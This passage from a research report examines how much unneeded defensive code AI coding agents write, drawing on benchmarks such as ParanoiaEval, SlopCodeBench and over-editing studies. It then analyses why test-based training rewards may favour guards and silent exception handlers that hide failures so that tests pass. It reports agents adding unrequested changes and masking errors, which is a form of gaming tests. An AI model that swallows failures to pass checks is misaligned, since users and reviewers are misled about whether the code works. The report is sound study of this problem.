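| Transfer | Running checks that another system will run | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| Mitigate | Testing more than the user asked for | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| Accept | Asking again, or keeping what the user wanted removed | 54.0% | 19.3% |

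Defensive code falls mainly under avoidance, where about 33 of the 50 pairs concern guards, exception handlers, locks or fallbacks. The largest group, with 11 pairs, covers checks for missing or invalid values that a rule inside the program already excludes. Another seven cover elaborate checks, broad handlers and silent defaults around data the project produces itself. Most of the remaining avoidance pairs deal with backups and with checkpoints or settings for throwaway work. A few pairs elsewhere also involve code, including five transfer pairs in which an agent might wrap its own retries around a library that already retries.

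The avoidance row therefore gives the best support for the complaint about AI-written code. Supplying the fact that ruled out the failure lowered the rate there by only nine percentage points, and Haiku 4.5, the most responsive model overall, showed no reduction on these pairs. By contrast, when the user named the tests to run, agents mostly ran only those. Repeated testing, backups and requests for confirmation can waste time and annoy the user, but they often leave nothing in the finished program, whereas an unneeded guard stays in the code until somebody removes it.

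Programmers disagree about which company's models have the problem. Some who replied to Karpathy in 2025 said that GPT models had it less or not at all. On the avoidance pairs, the four GPT models averaged 32.0% and the four Claude models 28.3%. These are later models, and each family ran in its own company's software, so the comparison doesn't show who was right in 2025, but it suggests that by 2026 the habit was not limited to one company's models.

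### Hard cases for the definition

The definition judges a precaution by current facts, so a precaution can become unnecessary without any change to its code. Another module of fontTools contains a fallback of the kind that the benchmark counts as unnecessary. It defines a replacement for `int.bit_count` if Python doesn't have it. People running Python 3.9 needed that fallback until the library stopped supporting their version, a change listed in NewReleases' *pypi fonttools 4.61.0*. Since September 2026, fontTools has required Python 3.11.

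It is more dangerous when an unnecessary precaution becomes necessary than the reverse. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage in six years because of a file that it generated itself. The file listed the features that a machine-learning model uses to recognise bots, normally about 60, and the software had room for 200. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates and pushed it over the limit. Cloudflare's newer software detected the problem, but its code assumed that loading the file would succeed, so it crashed. The older software kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors.

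Before the outage, a reviewer might well have called extra protection around that file paranoid, but Cloudflare afterwards decided to treat its own files with the same suspicion as user input. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) adds that the software should have fallen back on validated defaults and let the traffic through.

This doesn't refute the definition, which requires the evidence to entail that the failure cannot happen. The query that produced the file didn't specify which database to read, so nothing guaranteed the file's size. The only evidence for the assumption was that nothing had gone wrong before.

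A smaller outage 17 days later is another example. Cloudflare (2025) traced it to code that relied on every rule of a certain type having a particular piece of data. The code worked for many years, until somebody first used an emergency switch to turn off a rule of that type, which left the data missing. A check for missing data would have looked redundant all that time. The company's newer software, written in a language with a stricter type system, didn't have the bug. A type system that rejects the faulty program is much better evidence that a guard is unnecessary than years without a failure.

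The definition is too strict because it doesn't account for the chance that a later edit will remove a real guarantee. NIST calculates exposure to a risk as the loss multiplied by its probability. If an assumption has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking unnoticed, and the damage would be $100,000, the exposure is $100, which may be more than a short guard costs. For the `bit_count` change, the exposure is less than the cost of a guard, because an old version of Python would stop with an error naming the missing method the first time it ran the line.

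The definition has no minimum size, so even an unnecessary one-line guard counts towards the rate in full. The judge records it as "minor", along with any other addition of a line or two and any single lightweight check. Of the 400 runs with unnecessary precautions that the developers rated, 180 were minor. Satisfaction with the minor runs was 0.80 points lower than with clean runs, compared with 1.65 points lower for larger excesses, and developers would have accepted 52% of the minor runs unchanged. People evidently mind small excesses, but less than larger ones, so a benchmark that counts both alike makes the problem look more serious than its users would find it.

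The agent itself is hardest to judge when it never saw the fact that makes a precaution unnecessary. The definition is based on what the project and the instruction establish, whether or not the agent read the relevant part. Luo and colleagues had experts confirm that an agent would come across the decisive fact in the course of each task, and the judge notes whether it did, but the rate of unnecessary precautions includes cases where the agent missed it. This is reasonable from the user's point of view, because the unneeded guard is in the program either way. But the difference matters for explaining the precaution, because an agent that reads the minimum Python version and adds a fallback anyway has a different fault from one that never looks it up.

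The poor results on avoidance may be partly due to where the facts appear. Facts about mitigation and acceptance are in the instruction, where an agent is unlikely to miss them, while facts about avoidance and transfer are mostly in the project's files. In the fontTools pair, the note about Python 3.8 is in the file that the agent has to edit, but the declaration that makes the guard unnecessary is elsewhere. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that separating the two explanations would require pairs that put the same fact in both places.

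## How much unneeded code agents write

ParanoiaEval counts the runs that contain an unnecessary precaution, but does not measure how much of the code is unneeded. To measure that, researchers have compared agents' code with the smallest possible repair and with developers' patches for the same problems, and the two comparisons give very different impressions.

### Repairing one small bug

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, deliberately broke 400 short, working Python functions, for instance by turning `<` into `<=` or shifting an index by one. They therefore knew the smallest repair for each function, which was to undo the change. Half of these repairs change a single token (here, one name, number or symbol in the code), and none touches more than two lines. A model received the broken function and a description of the task, and had to return a working function.

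They call it over-editing when a model changes more code than the task requires. To measure it, they find the fewest tokens that somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version of the function into another, and divide by the length of the longer version. Calling this distance $d$, the broken function $C$, the smallest repair $G$ and the model's repair $M$, the excess edit distance is

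$$E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Suppose the broken function has 100 tokens and the smallest repair replaces one of them, a distance of 0.01. A model makes the same replacement and adds 60 tokens of checks. It has made 61 changes, and the function now has 160 tokens, so the distance is 0.38 and the excess is 0.37. The reported averages include only repairs that pass the tests.

In one task, changing one line fixes an off-by-one error and passes all five tests. GPT-5.4 passed the same tests but deleted five lines and inserted 60, which validated the inputs, converted data types, masked invalid numbers and resampled a curve. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, each model's median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the bug did not require a long repair.

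Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the excess averaged 0.195. For a 100-token function with a one-token bug, that is about 20 to 25 extra tokens. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the largest excess, 0.438, while Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning had 0.114. Both models date from 2025, when some commenters on Karpathy's post said that GPT models had the problem less. These measurements don't necessarily contradict those comments, because excess distance also counts rewriting unrelated to errors.

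To find out what the largest edits contained, the researchers expanded the set to 2,000 broken functions and collected 8,195 passing repairs from five models. GPT-5.5 labelled each repair without being told which model had written it, and a repair could receive several labels. The table shows the share of repairs with each label, both for the 530 repairs with an excess of at least 0.5 and for all passing repairs. The shares for all passing repairs are calculated from those reported for different levels of excess.

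| What the model did | 530 largest edits | All 8,195 passing repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Added broad validation, checks or fallbacks | 64.2% | about 25% |
| Solved the task again in a different way | 63.2% | about 14% |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | about 19% |
| Added features, such as extra plotting | 23.6% | about 12% |
| Added backup resources or hardcoded data | 3.2% | about 0.3% |

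The 64.2% figure applies to the worst repairs, which make up about 6% of those that passed. More than half of all passing repairs received no label. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 largest edits itself, and excluding them lowers the share with added checks to 53.0%.

The last row is closest to what Goedecke complained about. In one such repair, the bugs were in code that counts and sorts words, but GPT-5.5 also added a hardcoded backup list of stopwords (common words such as "the"). These fallbacks were rare, but short functions have few parts that can fail. The rate could be quite different in a program that depends on outside services.

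Asking models to preserve the original code reduced the excess. The original request ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the word "complete" may itself have encouraged additions. A second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". With that version, the excess fell in all 50 settings, and the average dropped from 0.195 to 0.131, about two thirds of its earlier level. The share of functions repaired rose slightly, from 81.5% to 83.7%, so the models evidently did not need the extra code to pass the tests.

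### Taking a patch apart

In a real project, nobody knows the smallest repair in advance. In the Microsoft study *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) therefore start from the finished patch and remove pieces of it. Their method, Delta Residue Attribution, replays the agent's edits to find which step last wrote each line, then divides the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. It undoes one block at a time and reruns the task's tests. If the tests still pass, the block counts as unneeded.

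In the paper's example, `parse_date("")` raises a `ValueError` but should return `None`. An agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, a check of the input's type, a renamed variable and a debugging message. The test fails only when the fix is removed, so the other three blocks are unneeded.

They applied this method to 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, all using GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. 6,728 runs were on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real Python projects, and 932 were on DeepSWE, whose tasks are longer. They graded the developers' own patches the same way.

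On SWE-bench Verified, the median of the 18 models changes 2.33 lines for every line in the developer's patch, but most of the additional material is not code. Of the edits that were either unneeded or to test files, 61% were to tests, 13% to documentation and only 21% to code. Counting code alone, the median model changes 0.86 lines for every line the developer changes. Many reviewers would welcome the tests, which caught 68.1% of the small bugs that the researchers planted in the agents' code, compared with 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests.

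On SWE-bench Verified, about 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers, and four showed no clear difference. The three that left more were all versions of Google's Gemini Flash. On DeepSWE, the shares were similar, at 20% for agents and 21% for developers.

Averaging over patches makes these percentages look small. A patch with only one code block counts as fully needed, because undoing that block undoes the whole fix, and half of the developers' patches have only one block. When all blocks are counted together, about 26% of the agents' blocks (3,987 of roughly 15,190) and 33% of the developers' (434 of 1,317) were unneeded.

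The method can also miss the kind of code that programmers complain about. Suppose an agent fixes `parse_date` like this:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    if not isinstance(text, str):
        return None
    if text == "":
        return None
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%Y-%m-%d")
```

If the agent added both checks, they form one block because they are next to each other. Removing the block breaks the handling of the empty string, so the whole block counts as needed, even though the first check is a silent fallback that hides the mistake if a caller passes a number. An `except` clause around a corrected line could go undetected in the same way. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that mixed blocks can give misleading results. If agents put unneeded checks next to their fixes more often than developers do, the comparison understates how much unneeded code agents write relative to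 developers.

### How the comparison with developers reverses

Tests don't capture everything a project needs, as the 33% for developers suggests, so the researchers added a stricter check for blocks that weren't needed to pass them. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that called the changed code with various inputs. Each script ran on the agent's full patch, the same patch without the block, and the developer's patch. If removing the block changed the behavior, and the developer's patch behaved like the full patch in that case, the block counted as needed.

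With the tests alone, the share of code that was needed was 2.3 percentage points higher for agents than for developers, but with the stricter check it was 4.5 points lower. Twelve models did worse than developers and none did better.

| When a block counts as needed | Agents' unneeded code | Developers' unneeded code |
|---|---|---|
| The task's tests fail without it | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| The tests fail, or it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch | 7.5% | 3.0% |
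| The tests fail, or it changes behaviour in any way | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The middle row favours developers by design because their own patch is the standard, so any developer's block that changes behaviour matches automatically. An agent's block doesn't count as needed if it handles an unusual input differently from the developer's patch, even if it does so sensibly. The check reclassified as needed 363 of the 432 developers' blocks it examined, but only 1,263 of the 3,559 agents' blocks.

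The last row makes everyone's code look better than it is, because a handler that swallows an exception also changes behaviour. The figures therefore don't settle whether agents write more unneeded code than people, but they make it hard to argue that agents are far worse on tasks of this kind.

The researchers examined blocks of agent-written code that the tests didn't need and found that 89% changed what the program did, so a reviewer can't safely skip such code. Some blocks, for example, raised or swallowed an exception on inputs similar to the tested ones. For 45% of the examined blocks, the developer's patch behaved as if the block weren't there, so the agent had made a change that nobody requested.

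The remaining 11% had no visible effect. Goel and colleagues describe them as inert guards or duplicate checks, which fits the definition of a redundant guard. These 408 blocks were about 3% of all the agents' code blocks, compared with 69 blocks, or about 5%, for developers. By this count, agents don't leave redundant guards at a higher rate than people do, although neither figure includes checks that share a block with needed code.

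### When agents write it, and whether they can remove it

Agents added 83% of the 3,987 unneeded blocks while writing what they presented as the solution, and another 11% while revising it. They added only 154 blocks while debugging, although the researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that much of the unneeded code would be left over from debugging. A language model classified the steps, and a second model agreed with it 89% of the time on whether a step was debugging. The result suggests that agents treat this code as part of the fix, so cleaning up scratch work would remove little of it.

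On SWE-bench Verified, a model's success rate had almost no relation to the share of its code that was needed (a rank correlation of −0.10). For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59 (p = 0.01), so models that solved more tasks tended to have a larger share of unneeded code. Adjusting for which tasks each model had solved weakened the correlation only slightly, to −0.52. ParanoiaEval's eight models showed the same tendency.

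The researchers also tried to clean up SWE-bench Verified patches without using the hidden tests. The percentages below use the stricter definition of need, and each method covers a somewhat different set of patches.

| Method | Unneeded code found | Removed code that was really unneeded | Patches that still passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the agent's own tests first pass | hardly any | not reported | 97.3% |
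| Ask the model to justify each change | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Remove code that the visible tests don't need | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

Stopping early achieved little because most of the unneeded code was already there when the agent's tests first passed. Asking the model to justify its changes was fairly safe, but it missed almost two thirds of the unneeded code.

The last method used the agent's own tests together with the project's existing ones. It found the most unneeded code, but more than half of what it deleted was needed, and it broke about one patch in nine. Most of its mistakes involved behaviour that neither set of tests covered. Code that handles rare failures is especially likely to be untested, so deleting everything the tests don't require would remove needed precautions along with unneeded ones.

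### Growth over repeated changes

These studies examine a single change to existing code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build programs from scratch and then extend their own work as the requirements grew. Its 36 problems have 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches Python files, then has to add support for two more languages, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections, and finally another three languages. At each stage the agent sees the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

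They measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. It depends on a function's cyclomatic complexity, $CC$, which is the number of independent paths through it, and on its number of lines, $SLOC$:

$$\mathrm{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

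Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a $CC$ above 10. For example, a function with 12 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 120. Four functions with 3 paths and 25 lines each have a mass of 15 apiece, or 60 together. A program made of these five functions has an erosion of 120/180, or 0.67.

That is close to the average erosion of 0.68 for the 15 models tested. Their average verbosity was 0.44. In 473 Python projects written by people, erosion averaged 0.34 and verbosity averaged 0.19. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects, and it rose faster in the agents' code.

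The human projects are an imperfect comparison because people weren't writing the same programs as the agents. Higher standards in famous projects don't explain the gap, since hobby projects scored about the same as major ones. But the agents were told only to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies, and they wrote new programs, whereas many of the human projects had existed for years.

Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed kinds of verbose and over-engineered code to avoid. It reduced verbosity by 28% to 36% in three GPT models, but in two of them the code still got worse from the first stage to the last. The share of stages that passed every test fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, saw a small improvement when they asked models to preserve existing code.

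General requests for quality can backfire. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared ten techniques for improving generated code on four models. With a single call to the model, instructions to write good code increased the number of maintainability problems that an automated checker found in every model's code.

### Whether agents add too many layers

An agent with high erosion puts too much code into a few large functions, which is almost the opposite of needless indirection, where code is spread over too many small ones. On one SlopCodeBench problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches instead of a shared helper function. Duplicated code also accounted for most of the growth in verbosity across the benchmark.

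*Needle in the Repo*, a benchmark by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, also found missing structure. It tested 23 combinations of model and software on 21 tasks in C++ projects. Of the 483 results, 64 behaved correctly but had the wrong structure. The systems had the most trouble dividing responsibilities between parts of a program and controlling which parts depend on which. However, the benchmark checks for shortcuts, so a system that added pointless layers could pass.

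Neither benchmark counts unnecessary wrappers or factories like the shop's `PriceFormatterFactory`. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) lists "overengineered solution" among the faults that developers attribute to AI. Agents may well add needless layers in some places and omit useful ones in others, but the measurements so far mostly document the omissions.

### AI-written code in public projects

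Benchmarks can't show what happens when people choose the tasks and review the results. A study by He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes in GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with changes over the same period in projects that didn't. Kadam reports that the adopting projects developed much faster for a while and then lost the advantage. But the rise in code complexity persisted, as did the rise in warnings from static analysers, which find likely problems by reading code without running it.

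This design gives better evidence of an effect than a measurement at a single time, because it accounts for trends that affect all projects. It gives weaker evidence about defensive code specifically, because the warnings cover many kinds of problems.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) identified 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) by AI tools in 6,299 public projects, using traces such as a co-author line naming the tool. They ran static analysers on the code before and after each commit to see which problems it had introduced. The most common was broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of all the problems introduced in Python code.

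One of these was in ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages. Claude Code wrote a `try` block that loaded a data file, followed by `except: pass`, so the program would ignore any failure to read the file. The project replaced this code within hours.

The broad exception handlers came from at most 8.5% of the commits, because only that share added any code smell. The count doesn't separate handlers that hide an error from those that report it. Overall, AI commits removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748).

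Liu and colleagues have no human comparison group, so they can't show that AI tools write broad handlers more often than people do. The earlier figures for human code aren't comparable, because they are shares of exception handlers in Java and C#, while Liu and colleagues' figures are shares of analyser warnings in Python. A search found no studies that directly compare how often agents and people write broad or empty handlers. This is surprising, because programmers often make this complaint and a program can easily count such handlers.

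Some developers complain of the opposite fault, that AI leaves out code the software needs. Tufano and colleagues examined commits that blamed AI for a problem, conversations in which ChatGPT apologised for a mistake, and interviews with 20 people who use AI coding tools. They found 44 instances of missing edge-case handling. In another 12 commits, developers fixed inadequate error handling or missing checks.

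Such reports overrepresent visible failures, as bug reports do in studies of human code. The commits also date from 2022 to October 2025, so many involve older models. Still, an agent can add unnecessary checks while omitting necessary ones, and telling it to write fewer checks would fix only the first problem.

### Why the measurements disagree

The difference comes partly from how much information the models had. In the experiment with short functions, the model had to answer in one reply, without running the code or seeing where the rest of a program used it. It had little evidence that any input was impossible, so its extra validation is easier to defend. The agents on SWE-bench Verified could read the project and run tests. They were also mostly newer models, so the lower figures may partly reflect progress, although Zhu and colleagues found that new releases did not always write less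 unneeded code than the ones they replaced.

The two methods can also give opposite results for the same patch. If a model rewrites a ten-line function as one continuous block that includes the correction, excess edit distance counts nearly all of the rewriting as excess. Goel and colleagues' method counts the whole block as needed, because the tests fail without it. Excess edit distance is better for detecting large rewrites around a small fix, and Goel and colleagues' method is better for finding separate additions elsewhere in a project.

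A model can change more code than the smallest possible repair requires and still leave less unneeded code than a developer would, because developers don't always write the smallest repair either. But a maintainer who has to review many more patches than before may have more unneeded code to read in total.

Finally, the studies define necessary code differently. Suppose an agent fixes a bug and, in a separate block, adds a handler that returns default settings if the settings file is missing. If no test removes the file, the handler is unneeded when judged by the tests alone. Under the stricter check, it counts as needed if the developer's patch also returned the defaults, but as unneeded if that patch let the program stop. ParanoiaEval's judge would count it against the agent only if something in the project or the request established that the file would always be there.

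A maintainer might disagree with all of these verdicts. Goel and colleagues prepared 80 blocks for people to label as required or excessive, but left the labelling for future work.

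## Why a reward for passing tests can favour defensive code

Studies of finished code can show how much of it is unneeded, but not why a model wrote it. The case against test-based rewards is an argument about incentives, with four premises:

1. The reward depends only on whether the program passes its tests.
2. A guard or fallback sometimes turns a program that would fail into one that passes.
3. Tests seldom penalise a program for having a guard it doesn't need.
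4. Training strengthens whatever tends to go with passing.

If all four are true, a model that adds a guard whenever it is unsure will earn more reward on some tasks and less on few. Training will then make the habit more common, even if the model doesn't intend anything by it.

Goedecke and *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, each make the argument in a sentence or two, without estimating the size of the effect. A small example can show the few quantities that size depends on.

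### A worked example

A task asks for a function that computes the price of an order. The model can read the order's discount in either of these ways:

```python
discount = order["discount"]
discount = order.get("discount", 0)
```

If the order has no discount field, the first line raises a `KeyError` and the second, guarded line uses 0. The model can't check whether any hidden test leaves the field out.

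The numbers below are made up for illustration. The rest of the program is correct with probability $p = 0.6$, whichever line the model chooses. There is a probability $q = 0.2$ that the hidden tests include an order with the field missing. When they do, a discount of 0 satisfies them with probability $d = 0.5$, and they require an exception with probability $e = 0.1$. In the remaining 40% of those cases, they require something else, such as the customer's usual discount, and both versions fail.

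The chances of passing are then

$$P_{\text{guarded}} = p(1 - q + qd) = 0.6 \times 0.90 = 0.540$$

$$P_{\text{unguarded}} = p(1 - q + qe) = 0.6 \times 0.82 = 0.492$$

and the difference is

$$pq(d - e) = 0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.048$$

The guarded program passes 54% of the time and the unguarded one 49.2%.

The usual method for turning such scores into training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Its standard version takes the advantage described earlier, an attempt's score minus its group's average, and divides it by the group's standard deviation, $s$:

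$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

Suppose half the attempts in a large group are guarded. The average score is 0.516 and the standard deviation is about 0.50, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +0.97 and each failing attempt about −1.03. Guarded attempts pass slightly more often, so their advantage averages about +0.05, compared with about −0.05 for unguarded attempts. Training therefore makes the guard a little more likely. Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation, as in *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains an agent to write tests. The average advantages are then +0.024 and −0.024, so training still favours the guard.

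The direction depends on whether $d$ is larger than $e$. The other quantities only change the size of the effect, unless the guard has a cost of its own:

| Version of the example | Guarded | Unguarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 54.0% | 49.2% | +4.8 points |
| Only 2% of test suites omit the field | 59.4% | 58.9% | +0.5 points |
| Tests accept the default and demand an exception equally often (30% each) | 51.6% | 51.6% | 0 |
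| Tests accept the default 10% of the time and demand an exception 50% of the time | 49.2% | 54.0% | −4.8 points |
| The guard itself breaks one correct program in ten | 48.6% | 49.2% | −0.6 points |

The developer can also easily reverse the incentive in this example by penalising the guard directly. If the developer subtracts more than 0.048 from the score of every attempt that contains the guard, leaving it out becomes the better choice.

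### Rewards that count more than tests

Some developers reward only test results. Together AI says it trained the coding agent DeepSWE-Preview (not the benchmark DeepSWE) with a positive reward if all the tests passed and zero otherwise. *CodeMidas* (2026) also uses rewards from running synthesised tests, with no learned judge. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that rewards based on running code were the dominant kind.

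The first premise is not true of every coding model, though. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the code-editor company Cursor, lists additional rewards for coding style and communication and penalties for poor use of tools. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that combines a score for the task with penalties for bad working habits and some credit for failed attempts. Masud and colleagues found that rewards based on human or model preferences were growing fastest. Their survey also includes a system that scores a patch by its similarity to a reference patch. That system would probably give a lower score to a patch with a guard that the reference lacks.

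The argument can also hold under a weaker premise, that the rest of the reward penalises a guard by less than the guard gains from the tests. For example, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, designed a reward for a bug-fixing agent. It gives 3.0 points for a correct patch, as judged by the task's tests. The other terms mainly concern the quality of the agent's own tests, and together they can shift the score by at most 2.6 points. A guard that turns a failure into a pass therefore raises the score by at least 0.4 points, whatever happens to the other terms, and none of those terms counts unneeded guards.

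Masud and colleagues recommend this general principle, because otherwise a tidy program that doesn't work could outscore an untidy one that does. But a style grader that can only mark down patches that have already passed can't penalize guards in failed attempts, so it has to deduct more for guards in passing ones. In the worked example, the deduction would have to exceed about 0.089 per passing patch with guards, compared with 0.048 if it applied to every attempt with guards.

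Cursor's style reward may be large enough to do this if it covers needless checks. Its length penalty is less promising. The penalty grows more slowly as an attempt gets longer, so that the model can work longer on hard tasks. A two-line check therefore adds less to the penalty in a long attempt than in a short one.

### When a guard rescues a program

Swallowing an exception often does nothing for the score. Take the price program from the start of this report, with a test that includes a dollar sign:

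```python
def test_dollar_sign():
    assert total(["4.50", "$2.00"]) == 6.50
```

Without a handler, `read_price` stops with a `ValueError`, and the version that returns 0.0 produces a total of 4.50. Both fail a test that checks for the exact answer, because hiding the error doesn't correct the total.

The handler helps when the operation that fails is outside what the test checks:

```python
def place_order(order):
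    save_order(order)
    try:
        send_receipt(order)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return "confirmed"
```

If `send_receipt` contains a bug, a test that only checks for "confirmed" passes with the `try` block and fails without it. The same happens if the code is correct but the machine running the tests has no mail server. Integration tests often check a result at the end of a long chain of operations, so there are more places where a `try` block can hide a failure than in a test of one small function.

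Extra error handling can also make a correct program fail. In *RobuNFR*, Lin, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked four models to solve short Python problems, first with no special instructions and then with ten differently worded requests for error handling, such as "Implement multiple exception handling strategies". On one set of problems, the requests raised GPT-4o's exception-handling statements from 0.03 to 0.94 per ten lines. But the share of problems solved on the first try fell for every model on every set of tests. The largest drop was for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 52.9% to 32.0%, a relative fall of 39%. The smallest was for GPT-4o, from 90.6% to 88.3%.

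One of the failures involved a function that should return `True` if three lengths form a right-angled triangle and `False` otherwise. Shortened and reworded, the model's answer worked like this:

```python
def right_angle_triangle(a, b, c):
    short, middle, longest = sorted([a, b, c])
    if short + middle <= longest:
        raise ValueError("not a triangle")
    return short**2 + middle**2 == longest**2
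```

Lengths of 1, 2 and 3 can't form a triangle, so the function raises an exception. The problem statement gives those lengths as an example, with `False` as the correct answer. Without the check, the last line would have returned `False`.

This result counts against any claim that defensive code generally helps programs pass tests. It also suggests which defensive code would survive training. The `raise` line made the program fail, but the program would have given the right answer on this example if the model had written `return False` instead. For positive lengths, the test couldn't detect that check, because the last line already returns `False` for any three lengths that don't form a triangle, which makes the check redundant.

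The experiment is limited evidence about training. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the instructions required error handling whether or not the problem needed it. Lin and colleagues also asked for readable, fast and well-designed code, and those requests often lowered the scores too, so part of the drop may come from giving a model any second goal. But asking for error handling lowered scores the most of the four in every comparison.

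Mohsin and colleagues tested a setup closer to that of an agent in training. They gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model eight different sets of instructions for fixing the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. In one set, called "defensive", they told the agent to assume that hidden tests would probe inputs well beyond the example in the bug report, and they listed cases to check, including missing values, zeros, malformed types and duplicates. They also told it to add as few guards as possible and place them where data enters the program, and warned that a check that rejects valid input is a new bug.

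They don't report how many bugs the agent fixed with the defensive instructions alone. The agent correctly fixed 305 bugs (61%) with at least one of the eight sets of instructions, more than it fixed with any single set. In eight ordinary attempts, the same model correctly fixed about 48% of the bugs at least once, a figure calculated from their results for two parts of the benchmark. Changing the approach evidently helps the agent fix some bugs it would otherwise miss, but these results don't show whether the defensive instructions contributed.

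Another of their experiments tested a related approach, in which the agent submitted a patch and then received instructions to assume it was wrong and audit it up to three times. The instructions included a long list of edge cases, "where the hidden tests live", and told the agent to reject fixes that swallow an exception. The agent fixed 184 bugs with the audits and 189 with a single plain attempt, which took less than a quarter as many steps. The five-bug difference is too small to mean much, but the result gives no sign that thinking harder about unusual inputs raises the score.

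That isn't a clean test of guards either, because 78% to 85% of the audits changed no code. But it suggests that the model's failures on these tasks mostly had other causes, such as editing the wrong part of the program, so $q$ in the worked example may be small.

As described earlier in this report, agents in ParanoiaEval passed no more often when they took an unnecessary precaution, and the models that Zhu and colleagues tested repaired slightly more functions when told to preserve the original code. Both results concern precautions that the task didn't need. The argument that a reward for passing tests favours defensive code depends on hidden tests that occasionally do need a precaution, and none of these studies has measured how often that happens in training.

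### What tests can notice

A guard can make a test fail only if it changes something the test observes. Hora and Fraser (2026), in *Exceptional Behaviors*, recorded every exception that occurred while the test suites of 25 Python systems ran. Of the 5,372 methods that the suites executed, 21.4% raised an exception at least once. Among those methods, a median of 10% of calls raised one.

Exceptions are therefore not especially rare during testing, but a test detects one only if it escapes from the code. Hora and Fraser give the example of a function in Python's email library that tries to encode some text, catches the exception if that fails, and returns `True` or `False`. The test suite calls it 32,846 times, and the exception occurs in 0.6% of the calls, but the tests receive only the returned values. This handler is correct, but tests would also miss an exception that a bad handler caught,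 unless the handler returned a wrong value and the tests checked for that error.

A reward for passing tests penalises a silent fallback if a test requires an exception. For example, Python's calendar library has a function that returns the number of days in a month and raises an exception if the month isn't between 1 and 12. Only three of the 221 calls in its test suite use an invalid month. If an agent changed the function to return a default for month 13, those three calls would still make the suite fail, and a reward that requires every test to pass would fall to zero. Existing tests can therefore protect exceptions that are already part of a mature project's interface. They do less for new code, where the outcome depends on whether the person who wrote the hidden tests thought of the failure and wanted it reported.

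When training tasks are based on bug reports, more tests may require the program to handle a failure than to expose it, because users report crashes. Among the bugs that Ebert and colleagues found, missing handlers also far outnumbered empty ones. Tests for fixes to missing handlers would presumably check that the program now handles the failure. But a made-up default might not pass those tests, so this evidence supports a low value of $e$ more than a high value of $d$.

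Better tests help with this problem. Lin and colleagues scored the same programs on larger test suites, with about 100 tests per problem, and the relative damage from extra error handling was greater in all eight comparisons. *CodeMidas* also cites work in which expanded tests exposed wrong programs that the original suites had accepted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and lists "No reward hacking" among the advantages of rewards from running code, arguing that well-written tests can't be gamed.

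A redundant guard doesn't change a program's output on any input that can occur, so even a perfect set of behavioural tests would give the program the same score with or without it. Better tests can remove the reward for hiding failures, but they can't penalise this kind of clutter.

The incentive to write defensive code also depends on how test results are combined into a reward. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. If only one test in ten leaves out the discount field, an otherwise correct program that crashes on it scores 0.9, rather than the zero it would get under all-or-nothing scoring. The guard's average gain in the worked example then shrinks from 0.048 to 0.0048, before any rescaling. All-or-nothing scoring therefore gives the model more reason to guard against unforeseen crashes.

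### Whether training picks up a small difference

A difference of 4.8 percentage points is hard to see in a single group. If eight of a group's sixteen attempts include the guard, on average 4.3 of those eight pass, compared with 3.9 of the eight without it. Luck can easily reverse that order, and when it does, training pushes the model away from the guard.

Over a whole training run, luck averages out. Together AI used about 4,500 problems. With sixteen attempts at each and the numbers from the worked example, the guarded half of the attempts would produce about 1,700 more passes than the unguarded half, roughly ten times the difference that chance would typically produce. If only 2% of test suites omitted the field, the surplus would be about 170 passes, which might barely affect a run of that size. Real training is messier because the model changes along the way and guards take many forms.

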